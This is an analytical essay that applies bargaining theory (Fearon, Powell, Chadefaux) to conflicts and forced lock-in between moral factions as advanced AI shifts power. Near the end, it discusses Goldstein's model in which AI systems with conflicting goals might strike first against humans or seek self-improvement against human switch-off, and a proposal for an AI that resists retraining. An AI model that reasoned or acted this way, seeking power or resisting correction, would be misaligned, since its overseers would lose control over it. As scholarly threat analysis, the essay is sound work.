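# Commitment problems between moral factions when advanced AI shifts power

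## Why groups that could strike a bargain sometimes fight

A commitment problem occurs when a bargain would leave all sides better off but fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Political scientists developed the idea mainly to explain wars between states. It may also apply to moral factions, which are groups that act together to have future resources used according to a shared moral view. Factions that disagree could face this problem if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) shifts power between them faster than they can bind themselves to a deal. Most people with moral views belong to no faction in this sense, because they have no joint plan and nobody who could sign a deal for them.

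Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two such factions. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitat disappears. Both are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. If each has an even chance, and winning is worth 100 to a faction and losing 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could offer to remove mainly the animals that the ecologists care about least (most insects, for example), keep some of everything, and add lifelike robots that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side might value such an arrangement at 60, in which case both would do better with a guaranteed compromise than with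 the race.

This would be a moral trade, an exchange that people with different moral views each judge an improvement by their own view. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, introduces the idea with two friends. Victoria, a vegetarian for the animals' sake, agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. In return Paul, who cares about poverty and not about animals, gives up meat. Either can end the deal at any time, and they check on each other by asking once a year. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), an early comment on Ord's idea, names "factual trust" as one issue with such swaps. Victoria needs some reason to believe that Paul isn't eating meat at work, though if he is, she has lost only a little money. Factions dividing up the far future could lose nearly everything if another faction cheated, so they would need stronger assurance than a yearly question.

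Many people agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but this may not keep their moral views from clashing badly. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to think the agreement is shallow. Health and wealth help with almost any goal, but once technology has supplied plenty of both, people turn to what they value for its own sake, and they disagree about that. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good and someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfied preferences both want to cure malaria today. With enough power to reshape minds, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss that leaves hardly any preferences to satisfy.

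"Fighting" here includes violence, sabotaging a rival's laboratories, seizing institutions such as courts or a company's board, and forcing terms through without the other side's consent. Forcing terms through is a serious option because of lock-in, which is fixing terms, values or control so that later actors cannot practically change them. In forced lock-in, one side uses its present power to do this without the other's agreement. A faction could do so without violence, for instance by writing its values into a constitution in the one year it has the votes. All of these methods use up resources, and all of them can fail.

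### Fearon's puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks how leaders who count the costs of war can still end up in one. War wastes something whoever wins, so both sides would do better to go straight to the final settlement, and both know this beforehand. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from agreeing. Fearon thought that most of the familiar explanations fail to do this, including the lack of a world government to stop the fighting and each side's expectation that it would gain more than it lost.

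The simplest version of his model has one period. Let the stake be 1, meaning all the resources whose use the ecologists and the welfarists dispute. Suppose the ecologists would win a fight with probability 0.7, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins. A fight is then worth 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 to the ecologists and 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 to the welfarists. The ecologists prefer any share above 0.65 to fighting. The welfarists prefer any share above 0.25, which means the ecologists' share must be below 0.75. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the ecologists between 0.65 and 0.75 to a fight.

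That interval is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B, it runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its position depends on the odds and its width on the costs. In his university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) reaches the same result by adding the smallest shares the two sides would accept. Here that is 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90, which leaves 0.10 of the stake, equal to the combined cost of fighting.

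Slantchev points out that whether the two sides fight doesn't depend on the current division. If the ecologists now hold only 0.5, they would rather fight than accept that share, but the welfarists would rather give them somewhat more than 0.65 than fight, so the division changes peacefully. Slantchev also notes that even a side that is certain to lose has something to bargain with. If the ecologists were sure of victory, fighting would still leave them 0.05 worse off, and the welfarists could hope to keep up to that much.

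The bargain can still be unfair. Tomasik accepts that such compromises give more to whoever has more power, and sees no way to avoid this. In Fearon's model, if the ecologists can take a share and leave the welfarists to accept it or fight, they take 0.75, the most the welfarists will tolerate. The welfarists get what a fight would have been worth to them, and the ecologists get everything gained by avoiding the fight.

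Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to the value of what is at stake. If factions are fighting over the far future, and so over the resources of a galaxy, the costs of a war that destroyed a large part of today's wealth might be very small by this measure. If each side's cost were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting would shrink to between 0.699 and 0.701. A deal would still be possible, but a small error about the odds of winning would be enough for the two sides to miss it. The range stays wide only if fighting damages the stake, say by risking human extinction or by leaving the winner with badly chosen terms that nobody can undo.

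The result assumes that there is a true probability of each side winning, that the stake is divisible, and that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure thing of the same average size. Tomasik describes an agent that violates the third assumption. It thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size, so it values half the matter in the universe only a quarter as much as all of it. If this agent took the ecologists' place, a fight would still be worth 0.65 to it, but it would need a share of about 0.81 to value peace as much. The welfarists will concede at most 0.75, so no bargain exists. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, and Fearon thinks they are rare among state leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception.

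### Three ways to miss a bargain

Fearon accepts three explanations for why sides that reason well sometimes fail to settle even when a bargaining range exists: private information that they have a motive to misrepresent, commitment problems, and stakes that cannot be divided.

Private information can keep two sides from finding a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Suppose the welfarists believe that the odds are even. They expect 0.45 from a fight, so they will not let the ecologists have more than 0.55, while the ecologists, who know that they are more likely to win, insist on 0.65. The two sides can't correct the error just by comparing notes, because each gains by looking stronger or more determined than it is, and so neither can take the other's word. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning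 had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it would fight. Berlin had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In 1904 Japan knew far better than Russia how well its army would do, but it couldn't prove this without revealing the plans its chances depended on. A faction with a secret lead in AI might be in much the same position, since proving the lead would win it better terms but also show its rivals what to sabotage.

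Commitment problems can arise even when neither side is hiding anything. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to an open gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can rely on it. Repeated dealings don't help, because the first one betrayed is killed and can't retaliate.

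The same thing can happen between factions when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose the ecologists would win with probability 0.8 if they struck first and 0.6 if the welfarists did. The ecologists would then need a share of at least 0.75 to keep the peace. The welfarists, who would win with probability 0.4 if they struck first, would need at least 0.35, which leaves at most 0.65 for the ecologists. Some divisions are still better for both factions than a fight, since they can't both strike first, but none gives both enough to keep them from attacking.

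The gunslingers lack a credible promise, one that its maker will still have reason to keep, or be unable to break, when the time comes. Shifts in power directly undermine such promises. If the ecologists' odds rise from 0.7 to 0.9, the bargaining range moves to between 0.85 and 0.95, and they would gain by breaking an earlier promise to settle for 0.7. The ecologists are then the rising faction, the side whose power to get its way is growing, and the welfarists are the declining faction. Welfarists who see this coming may be drawn to preventive conflict, fighting now because they expect to be weaker later.

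The commitment explanation matters most when AI shifts power between factions. Better communication could in principle correct a misunderstanding about the odds of winning, but it doesn't solve a commitment problem, which can arise even when both factions agree exactly on today's odds and tomorrow's and understand each other's motives perfectly. Nor does the rising faction have to be greedy or dishonest. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers rival great powers that have agreed to share future resources. It argues that sanctions and a bad reputation normally give a state some reason to keep its word, but stop mattering to a state that can put itself beyond its rivals' reach by breaking it.

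States have no court above them to enforce their agreements, but most moral factions live inside countries with courts and police, which enforce many agreements between people who dislike each other. The explanation for why states fight may therefore not carry over to ordinary disputes between moral factions. This objection is weaker when the factions control different countries, or when the power at stake includes power over the courts and the police.

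Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three explanations, because side payments, links to other issues, or even a lottery can usually make an all-or-nothing dispute divisible. He did not have to settle the harder question of whether a faction would accept payment for giving up a moral principle.

### How AI could move power between factions

Tomasik suggests that a side's chance of winning depends roughly on its financial, political, cultural and technological resources and its potential for growth. AI could change all of these, and who gains depends on how it changes them.

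AI shifts power most directly through control of computing, wealth and weapons. A faction that owns the chips and data centres can run more AI systems, which can earn money, do research and design arms. At the extreme, a faction gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep doing so. In a made-up example from Forethought's 2026 essay, two powers start with 10 units of resources each. The one that gains a decisive strategic advantage ends up with 10,000, and the other falls to 1. Short of such an advantage, how much money matters depends on how governments hand out new resources. If they auction claims to other stars, a faction with twice as much money can buy twice as many stars.

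If governments instead give every citizen an equal claim, a faction's number of supporters matters more than its wealth. Today a moral movement grows slowly, by raising children and winning converts. Digital minds, meaning conscious or person-like beings that run on computers, could change that. According to the 2025 essay from Forethought, people will probably be able to design such beings to order, and there is a risk that someone will design them to enjoy servitude and never complain. If the law gave digital minds votes or property, a faction with enough computing power could also create its own supporters. No faction can take that legal decision for granted, so factions would have strong reason to fight over it.

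Persuasion is a third route. An AI system that argues well can talk to millions of people at once, at little cost to whoever runs it. Pressure from a stronger party can also change moral views over time, and Forethought collects historical cases of this. The Mormon Church had treated polygamy as a defining practice, but in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US federal government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain pushed many countries into abolishing slavery, and Germany and Japan took up democratic values after losing the Second World War. These cases suggest that a faction that loses power may later lose its members.

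The remaining route is to write the rules or set the values of the AI systems. Forethought expects people to rely on AI advisers that differ in training and personality, and thinks this could lead people who start with similar views to end up far apart. Whoever decides how the most widely used adviser weighs animal suffering against wild nature can influence everyone who consults it. If AI systems also come to run administration, policing and armies, their instructions will determine what those institutions will and won't do.

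Fearon describes a further commitment problem over strategic territory, which could also arise over computing and the values of AI systems. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands mattered little in themselves, but the Finns believed that he would use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A faction that hands over computing likewise loses some of its ability to resist the next demand. Fearon adds that the problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the odds of winning, because otherwise the sides can trade in small steps and adjust as they go. Factions could trade computing that way, one data centre at a time, but the authority to set the values of a single AI system on which everyone depends would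 be much harder to divide.

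## The view that a large shift in power leads to conflict or forced lock-in

Factions can still reach a bargain when power is shifting, because the rising faction would rather make concessions than fight and can start making them at once. The problem arises when the concessions must be so large that some have to come after the shift, when the rising faction no longer has a reason to make them.

### A model with two periods

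This time the ecologists are the declining faction. Control of the disputed resources is worth 1 in each of two periods, for a total of 2. The ecologists would win a fight in the first period with probability 0.7, but in the second with probability only 0.2. The winner of a first-period fight keeps the resources permanently, and the fight reduces each side's total payoff by 0.05.

Fighting today gives the ecologists an expected 0.7 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.35. If they wait, the welfarists would win a fight in the second period with probability 0.8. That fight would be worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 to the welfarists, so they will not settle for less, and the ecologists can get at most 0.25 in that period. Even if the welfarists let the ecologists have everything in the first period, peace is worth only 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 to the ecologists. This is 0.10 less than they expect from fighting, so they fight.

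Suppose the welfarists promised the ecologists 0.35 of the second period instead of 0.25. That would bring the ecologists' total to 1.35, as much as they expect from a fight today. The welfarists would keep 0.65, whereas a fight today is worth only 0.3 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.55 to them, so they would prefer this deal. But in the second period they could get 0.75 by fighting or threatening to, so they would no longer accept 0.65. The ecologists can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust the promise.

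Peace is possible if the ecologists' chance of winning falls less. If it drops only to 0.5, a fight in the second period is worth 0.45 to the welfarists, so they could leave the ecologists as much as 0.55. The ecologists would then need only 0.80 of today's resources to reach 1.35. Even if the welfarists later bargained as hard as they could and left them 0.45, 0.90 of today's resources would be enough. With these numbers, if the ecologists' later chance of winning is below 0.3, even everything the welfarists have today is too little to prevent a fight.

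Most of this depends on the assumption that a fight today settles both periods. If the winner had to bargain again in the second period at the new odds, the ecologists would get 0.65 now and at most 0.25 later by attacking today, for a total of at most 0.90. They would do much better to take the welfarists' money. Preventive conflict is therefore worthwhile only if the victory lasts. Winning an election usually settles little beyond the next election, but control over the values of AI systems that run the courts and the army might settle a great deal.

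### Powell's condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, noticed that models of coups, civil wars, preventive wars and administrative law all describe the same problem. Two sides have to divide a flow of benefits each period, and they cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use power, violent or not, to lock in a share of the flow, but doing so destroys part of it. The amount each can lock in changes over time.

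Powell's condition for bargaining to fail is that what the declining side can secure by using its power today, plus the discounted value of what the rising side will be able to secure next period, exceeds the value of everything there is to divide from today on. No peaceful division can then give both sides as much as they could secure. In symbols, the condition is M_D + δM_R > B, where M_D is the declining side's amount, M_R is the rising side's, and B is the total to be divided. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both sides give to next period's benefits relative to today's.

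The two-period example has no discounting, so δ is 1. The ecologists can secure 1.35 today and the welfarists 0.75 tomorrow, for a total of 2.10, which exceeds the stake of 2. If the ecologists' chance falls only to 0.5, the total is 1.35 + 0.45 = 1.80, which is 0.20 less than the stake. Powell also states the condition by comparing the growth of the rising side's power with what the two sides save by not fighting. The welfarists can secure 0.55 today and 0.75 tomorrow, a gain of 0.20, while peace saves only 0.10.

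Powell proves that if this condition holds at some point in every waste-free course of events, then every equilibrium involves waste. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.) Better negotiators would therefore not help unless they found a way to change what the two sides can do.

A long relationship can keep both parties honest if the game repeats unchanged and both care enough about the future, since each has future dealings to lose. Powell shows that his condition for conflict can never hold in such a game, because nobody's power shifts. The promise becomes worthless because power shifts, and a longer future does not fix that.

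In one of the models he draws on, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, both factions live in the same country. A poor majority governs, and a coup is worthwhile for the rich minority only during a recession. The rich would hold off in return for several years of low taxes. But the poor can't cut taxes below zero in any one year, so they have to promise some of the tax relief for later years, and once the economy recovers and the threat of a coup has gone, they will raise taxes again. The rich therefore mount a coup during the recession. Courts can't enforce the deal, because whoever governs sets tax policy.

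### When nearly everything lies in the future

The two-period model favors the welfarists in one respect, because it makes half of the total stake available today for them to offer in a deal. Factions dividing up the cosmic future would have almost nothing to offer now, since the resources in use today are a vanishingly small part of that future.

In this example, the whole stake is worth 1, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. The ecologists' chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the same drop that left room for peace before, but the first period now holds only 1 percent of the stake. Fighting today is worth 0.65 to the ecologists. The best peace they can count on gives them that 1 percent plus 0.55 of the remaining 99 percent, or about 0.555 in all, so they fight.

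The following table gives the value of the best peace the ecologists can count on. They will fight if this value is below 0.65.

| Ecologists' later chance of winning | Present holds 50% of the stake | Present holds 10% | Present holds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.825 | 0.685 | 0.654 |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.595 | 0.555 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.258 |

Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls from p to p′, and fighting costs the declining side c_D and the rising side c_R, as shares of the stake. As the present's share approaches zero, fighting now is worth p − c_D to the declining side, and waiting is worth at most p′ + c_R. The declining side therefore fights if p − p′ > c_D + c_R, that is, if the fall in its chance of winning exceeds the two sides' combined costs. Here the fall is 0.2 and the combined cost is 0.10. Powell reaches the same limit with infinitely many periods,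 as the discount factor approaches 1.

Patience therefore makes the problem worse. A faction that cared mainly about the next ten years would settle for the resources of those ten years, but a faction that gives equal weight to every century for the next billion years would not. Some of the people most concerned about the far future think roughly like the second faction.

One-off losses such as ruined cities are tiny as a share of a cosmic stake. At the earlier figure of 0.001 for each side, a fall from 0.70 to 0.69 would be enough to start a fight. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), raises this point about one of Fearon's models, in which war causes a one-off loss. If the two sides are patient enough, that loss is in effect zero, and a sudden shift of any size can cause war. Powell finds it more natural to suppose that war destroys a fixed fraction d of all present and future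 benefits, in which case the shift has to exceed d/(1 − d) to cause war.

The risk of human extinction is a cost of this second kind. If a fight between factions had a one in ten chance of ending humanity, d would be 0.1, and a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in a faction's chance of winning would still lead to a fight. If the ecologists' chance were about to drop from 0.7 to 0.5, it would take an extinction risk of one in six to deter them, and if it were about to drop to 0.2, it would take a risk of one in three. In the model, both sides know these risks and accept them.

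Few people reason this way. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill for a larger share of the galaxy has a reason not to fight that doesn't weaken as the resources at stake grow, and moral factions presumably contain many such people. The result applies in full only to a faction that judges everything, including its own violence, by the effect on far-future resources. It applies much more widely if a faction can win without killing anyone.

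### Shifts that come slowly

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it seems to require a sudden shift in power. He was unsure how often shifts are large and fast enough to meet it. They clearly can be in a two-party legislature, where a party that loses its majority loses much of its power at once. But he had earlier suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too little to explain wars in this way, though he admitted that it is hard to put realistic numbers into such a simple model.

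Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, models shifts in power that play out over any number of periods. He finds a sufficient condition for war that covers more cases than earlier work did, and shows that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist.

The same kind of arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose the ecologists' chance falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in twenty steps of 0.01, each far smaller than the combined cost of 0.10, and that those twenty periods together hold 2 percent of the stake. Even if the welfarists handed over everything in dispute throughout the decline, the ecologists would end up with at most 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.55, or about 0.56, well below the 0.65 they expect from fighting at the start. The result depends on the size of the whole fall and on how much the welfarists can hand over while it lasts. A century is short compared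 with a stake that lasts billions of years, so the argument could apply even if AI shifted power gradually.

But it would have to produce a shift that people can foresee. The ecologists fight at the start only because they know what the twenty steps will add up to. Real factions would be guessing, and a faction that has lost one percentage point may reasonably hope to win it back.

Krainin also finds that a shift may lead to war only after a delay. A declining faction may benefit from collecting concessions while its odds of winning fall slowly, then fighting when they are about to fall faster. A few peaceful years of AI development would therefore be weak evidence against the argument, which also makes it hard to test.

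### Other problems with the same cause

Fearon described preventive war, first-strike advantages and bargaining over sources of power as separate commitment problems. Powell shows in his 2006 article that his own condition explains all three.

A faction that negotiates when it could strike first gives its rival the chance to strike instead. In the earlier first-strike example, negotiating lowers the ecologists' chance of winning by 0.2, even though nobody's resources have changed. This loss is larger than the 0.10 the two sides gain by avoiding conflict, so bargaining fails as it does in preventive war.

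Concessions that strengthen the other side have a similar effect, unless they can be made in the small steps that Fearon described. The rising side then demands as much as the weakening side will accept at each step, and the weakening side keeps conceding. This avoids war but may leave the weakening side with very little. If fighting destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, as Powell assumes, a single concession leads to war only if it shifts the odds of winning by more than d/(1 − d), so minor advantages of terrain would not normally be enough.

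Powell reduces Fearon's three explanations to two by treating indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. If the sides cannot divide a stake, they can draw lots for it, with the same odds that each would have in a fight, and avoid the losses of fighting. Tomasik's agent, for example, values all the matter in the universe four times as much as half of it. No fixed share would satisfy both that agent and its rival, but both would prefer a draw at odds of 0.7 to a fight at the same odds. However, the loser of the draw would be as strong as before and could still start the fight, so neither side can rely on the other's promise to accept the result.

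Powell also applies the condition within each side, which matters for moral factions because few of them are united. Suppose a fight would destroy a tenth of the stake and the ecologists would win it with probability 0.7. Fighting is then worth 0.63 of the original stake to the ecologists, and the welfarists would concede up to 0.73 to avoid it, so a deal is possible. But the ecologists' leaders control 80 percent of whatever the movement gains if they stay in charge, and 20 percent if an internal opposition replaces them. They have a 50 percent chance of staying in charge after a compromise and an 80 percent chance after a victory. They would therefore need a deal worth about 0.86 of the stake, which is more than the welfarists would offer. The opposition could rescue the deal by guaranteeing the old leaders a good living, but only if the leaders could trust the guarantee.

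Powell also describes a mechanism that needs no shift in power. Suppose two factions each hold half of the stake, and each must spend 0.15 of the stake every period on defences against the other. Peace leaves each of them 0.35. A fight at even odds that destroys a tenth of everything is worth 0.45 to each, because the winner no longer has to arm. In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Factions that expected to guard against each other for a million years might reach the same conclusion. They would do better to disarm together, but each would have to trust the other's promise to stay disarmed.

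### Forcing terms through instead of fighting

A declining faction that cannot or will not use violence may still be able to limit what its successors can do. Powell treats this as the same problem, using a model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo in which two parties alternate in office at random. In each period, a party gets a payoff of 1 if only its own policy is in force, 0 if only its rival's is, and something in between if both are. The party in office can overturn its rival's policy and can insulate its own, for instance by giving it to an agency whose procedures can be challenged in court. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2002) describes the usual view that insulated agencies are harder to sabotage but less effective.

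Suppose party A holds office 20 percent of the time, each party gets 0.7 when both policies are in force, and an insulated policy is worth nine tenths as much as an ordinary one to the party that made it. If each party always overturned the other's policy, A would average 0.2 and B 0.8. If both held back, each would get 0.7. B therefore does better by overturning A's policy, and A is in office too rarely to make B regret doing so. So when A holds office, it insulates its policy and from then on gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 whenever both policies are in force. Mutual restraint would have given A 0.7 and left B no worse off than it is with A's policy fixed in place, but A could not rely on B to hold back.

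If each party held office half the time, always overturning would bring an average of only 0.5, and both would have good reason to hold back. So a party is most tempted to entrench its policies when it is in power now but expects to be out for a long time. De Figueiredo finds that uncertainty about who will win makes parties more cooperative, at least where few groups can block a change of policy. Earlier writers had thought that politicians insulate their policies mostly when they face such uncertainty.

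Forced lock-in by a moral faction would follow the same pattern on a larger scale. If the ecologists had a majority on the board of the leading AI company and expected to lose it in two years, they could write the protection of wild ecosystems into the company's AI systems in a form that no later board could alter. This would involve no attack and perhaps no lawbreaking. In the model, the chance that the lock-in holds would replace the chance of victory.

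Forced lock-in does a different kind of harm from war, because it prevents later trade and deliberation. If the ecologists write the terms alone, they will protect every insect, including those they hardly care about and would gladly have exchanged for something else. The welfarists cannot trade with them afterwards because nobody can change the rule, and any mistake in the ecologists' thinking becomes permanent. Both losses grow with the amount at stake. A bad rule for a galaxy lasts as long as the galaxy, whereas people can rebuild a bombed city. In this respect, a faction should need to expect a larger loss of power to force terms through than to start a war whose damage is soon over.

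But a faction counts the loss of deliberation only if it thinks it might be wrong. In the earlier case, almost all value lies in the future, the ecologists' chance is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and waiting will bring them at most 0.55. Suppose they think there is a one in four chance that further reflection would show their terms to be worthless. Forcing those terms through is then worth 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53, which is less than 0.55, so they wait. If they put the chance of error at one in ten, forcing the terms through is worth 0.63, and they go ahead. By this reasoning, the factions with the fewest doubts are the most likely to force their terms on everyone, and their terms may also be the ones that most need correcting.

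The pace of events also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, considers AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and so bring on hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Each decision would give whoever holds power at the time a chance to entrench. At first the declining faction would have the stronger motive to do so, because the rising faction gains by waiting and the declining faction expects that its rival could impose terms after the shift.

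### Rival states, AI systems and middle powers

States racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, fit the model closely. Most of them would much rather have a guaranteed share of the wealth from another country's superintelligence, with their sovereignty intact, than fight a war between nuclear powers. But no one could punish a winner with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking that guarantee, so the others have a motive to attack first. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Satellite images can show how many data centres a country has but not which algorithms they run, so a state may not know how large a shift to expect.

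Moral factions lack the armies and governments that let such states order a strike on a foreign data centre. Ecologists and welfarists often live in the same cities and work for the same companies, so an attack on the other side's infrastructure would mostly hit their own. They are more likely to entrench their terms than to attack. They are also harder to satisfy than the many states that would be content if a stronger neighbour left them alone, because a welfarist who objects to animal suffering objects to it just as much in the ecologists' half of the galaxy.

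In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein treats humanity as the side losing power. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. (If they were vastly stronger, he thinks, bargaining theory would be as little use as it is for explaining why people step on ant-hills.) He uses a two-round model like the one above, and expects the odds to shift steadily in the AI systems' favour as they improve, possibly in jumps. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack early, and AI systems that foresee such an attack may attack even earlier.

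Some of the bargains Goldstein considers would themselves shift power. AI systems might want the right to improve themselves, and humans might want to be able to switch them off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a small improvement would make the AI systems a little more powerful. By Fearon's and Powell's reasoning, this is too pessimistic. The two sides can bargain over a small shift, and only a jump in power that outweighs the costs of fighting prevents an agreement. Goldstein does expect jumps, partly because some abilities have appeared suddenly in larger language models, but a sudden rise in a test score need not mean a sudden rise in the chance of winning a war.

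His case is harder than that of moral factions in one way and easier in another. Human enemies have often limited wars by respecting conventional boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no territory or civilians, which would leave the two sides without such boundaries to settle on. Rival moral factions are made up of people and share most of these conventions. But people build the AI systems and can try to shape their goals before any conflict starts, while the ecologists have no such influence over the welfarists.

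Forethought's Tom Davidson looks at countries that have influence now and may soon lose it, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, and imagines the United States producing 99 percent of the world's output. These middle powers can impose costs on the United States, chiefly by selling chips and chip-making equipment to China instead, though they were never likely to defeat it. The longer they wait, the smaller those costs (c_R in the model) become and the less they can demand, so he wants them to use their leverage now.

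He suggests that they bargain for continued access to the most advanced AI. Later, once governments take the stakes seriously, they could also demand kill switches on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if the United States cut them off. The two-period model helps explain the appeal of kill switches. If the ecologists could raise the welfarists' cost of a later fight from 0.05 to 0.15, a fight in the second period would be worth only 0.65 to the welfarists, and the promise of 0.35 that failed before would become credible. Kill switches would give the weaker side leverage after the shift, but they would also give it a weapon and give the stronger side a reason to disable the switches.

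In the second part of the Forethought plan, the middle powers insist that American superintelligence refuse to help crush them. On Davidson's hopeful view, the United States would give up little it wants, since it could still grow as rich as it liked and would gain trading partners who do not threaten its data centres. On his gloomy view, the commitment would bind only if the United States could not attack however hard it tried, even by retraining the AI, switching it off or changing the law. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to the AI, which Americans might well think insane. Other countries would also struggle to verify the handover, because they would have to judge who would win a struggle between the AI and everyone who might try to disable it. Davidson thinks a gradual handover is more realistic, with no clear moment at which people lose the ability to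 take back control.

Davidson's middle powers are asking the United States for something it may have little wish to withhold. If it promises to leave Japan alone, it gives up an option it probably never meant to use. Ecologists who promised to keep half the galaxy free of wild animals would be giving up what they organised to protect. A declining moral faction may therefore need much more leverage than the middle powers do, and it may have no chips to withhold.

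## The view that the rising side can make its restraint credible

The ecologists distrust the welfarists' promise because the welfarists will soon be strong enough to gain by breaking it. The welfarists could solve this by giving up some of that future strength. Chadefaux (2011) observes in *Bargaining over power* that in most models of preventive war, two sides can bargain over territory or money but not over power, which shifts by itself. Real states also negotiate over fleets, missiles and how close to the border they station troops. When he lets the two sides bargain over power in a two-period model, they never fight.

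### Giving up future power

In the earlier example, the ecologists' chance of winning was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.2. They expected 1.35 from fighting at once and at most 1.25 from peace. Suppose the welfarists cap their own growth, perhaps by buying fewer chips, so that the ecologists keep a 0.3 chance. A fight in the second period is then worth 0.65 to the welfarists instead of 0.75, so they can leave the ecologists 0.35. If the welfarists also hand over everything in the first period, the ecologists get 1.35, which is just enough to keep the peace. The welfarists get 0.65, more than the 0.55 they would expect from fighting at once.

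The ecologists can now believe a promise of 0.35, which they had no reason to believe before, because the welfarists would no longer gain by breaking it. If the ecologists expect hard bargaining later, they will insist on keeping a chance of 0.4 instead of 0.3. The welfarists still end up with 0.65, since they win back through hard bargaining what they lose under the stricter cap.

Chadefaux's proof uses an even simpler offer, in which the two sides freeze the balance of power and divide everything accordingly. The ecologists would take 0.7 in each period and the welfarists 0.3, for totals of 1.4 and 0.6, and both would do better than by fighting. This works however large or sudden the shift would otherwise have been. He concludes that a shift in power between two sides cannot explain a war by itself, and that something must also have kept them from bargaining over power.

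Chadefaux gives several cases of states limiting their own military power. After the First World War the United States was on course to overtake the British navy, but in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it agreed to limits that required it to scrap ships, some still under construction. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held his fleet to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. These cases illustrate the idea but don't test it, because Chadefaux chose them for showing restraint. He argues that many more cases leave no trace, since a state that expects trouble may never begin the build-up. That may well be true, but the lack of a trace makes the claim hard to check.

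Moral factions inside one country could still share power, even though they have no fleets to scrap. Chadefaux mentions ruling elites that extended the vote, and civil war settlements that divided military power between former enemies. A rising faction could similarly give its rival seats on a company's board, or a veto over changes to an AI system's values.

### Where the offer breaks down

The offer may fail if the things that give a faction power are also things it wants for their own sake. Unlike warships, which have little use except in fighting, money and computing are useful for nearly everything. Fearon showed in a 1996 conference paper that two sides can still avoid war in this situation, but Chadefaux finds that this depends on both sides caring equally about the future.

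Suppose the ecologists' odds of winning later depend on their share of today's resources. With a share of 0.75, they would have a 0.4 chance of winning later, and with 0.85 they would have a 0.5 chance. Welfarists who care equally about both periods could give the ecologists 0.85 now and split the second period evenly. The ecologists would get the 1.35 they need, and the welfarists would keep 0.65. But welfarists who care only about the first period expect 0.25 from a fight, so they will give up at most 0.75. The ecologists would then get at most 0.75 + 0.45 = 1.20, which is less than they need, so they would fight.

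The dangerous case is therefore a patient declining side facing an impatient rising one. Chadefaux admits that this is hard to test on states, because nobody can directly observe how much a government cares about the future. It is easier to guess how patient a moral faction is. For example, welfarists who want to help the animals alive today have a reason to hurry that ecologists planning for the next million years do not.

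A faction that weakens itself to reassure one rival also weakens itself against all the others. In Chadefaux's three-player model, a state between two rivals may prefer to fight one of them rather than make concessions that would leave it exposed to the other. The model omits alliances, which might reduce this danger. Even so, if welfarists reassured the ecologists by no longer buying chips, they could lose control of the future to a third group that cares about neither animals nor wilderness. The risk grows with the number of such groups.

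Some capabilities also can't be divided. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon. A state that gives up the weapon may then have to fear its rival, but if it keeps the weapon, it has conceded too little. Control over a single AI system that everyone relies on could present the same choice.

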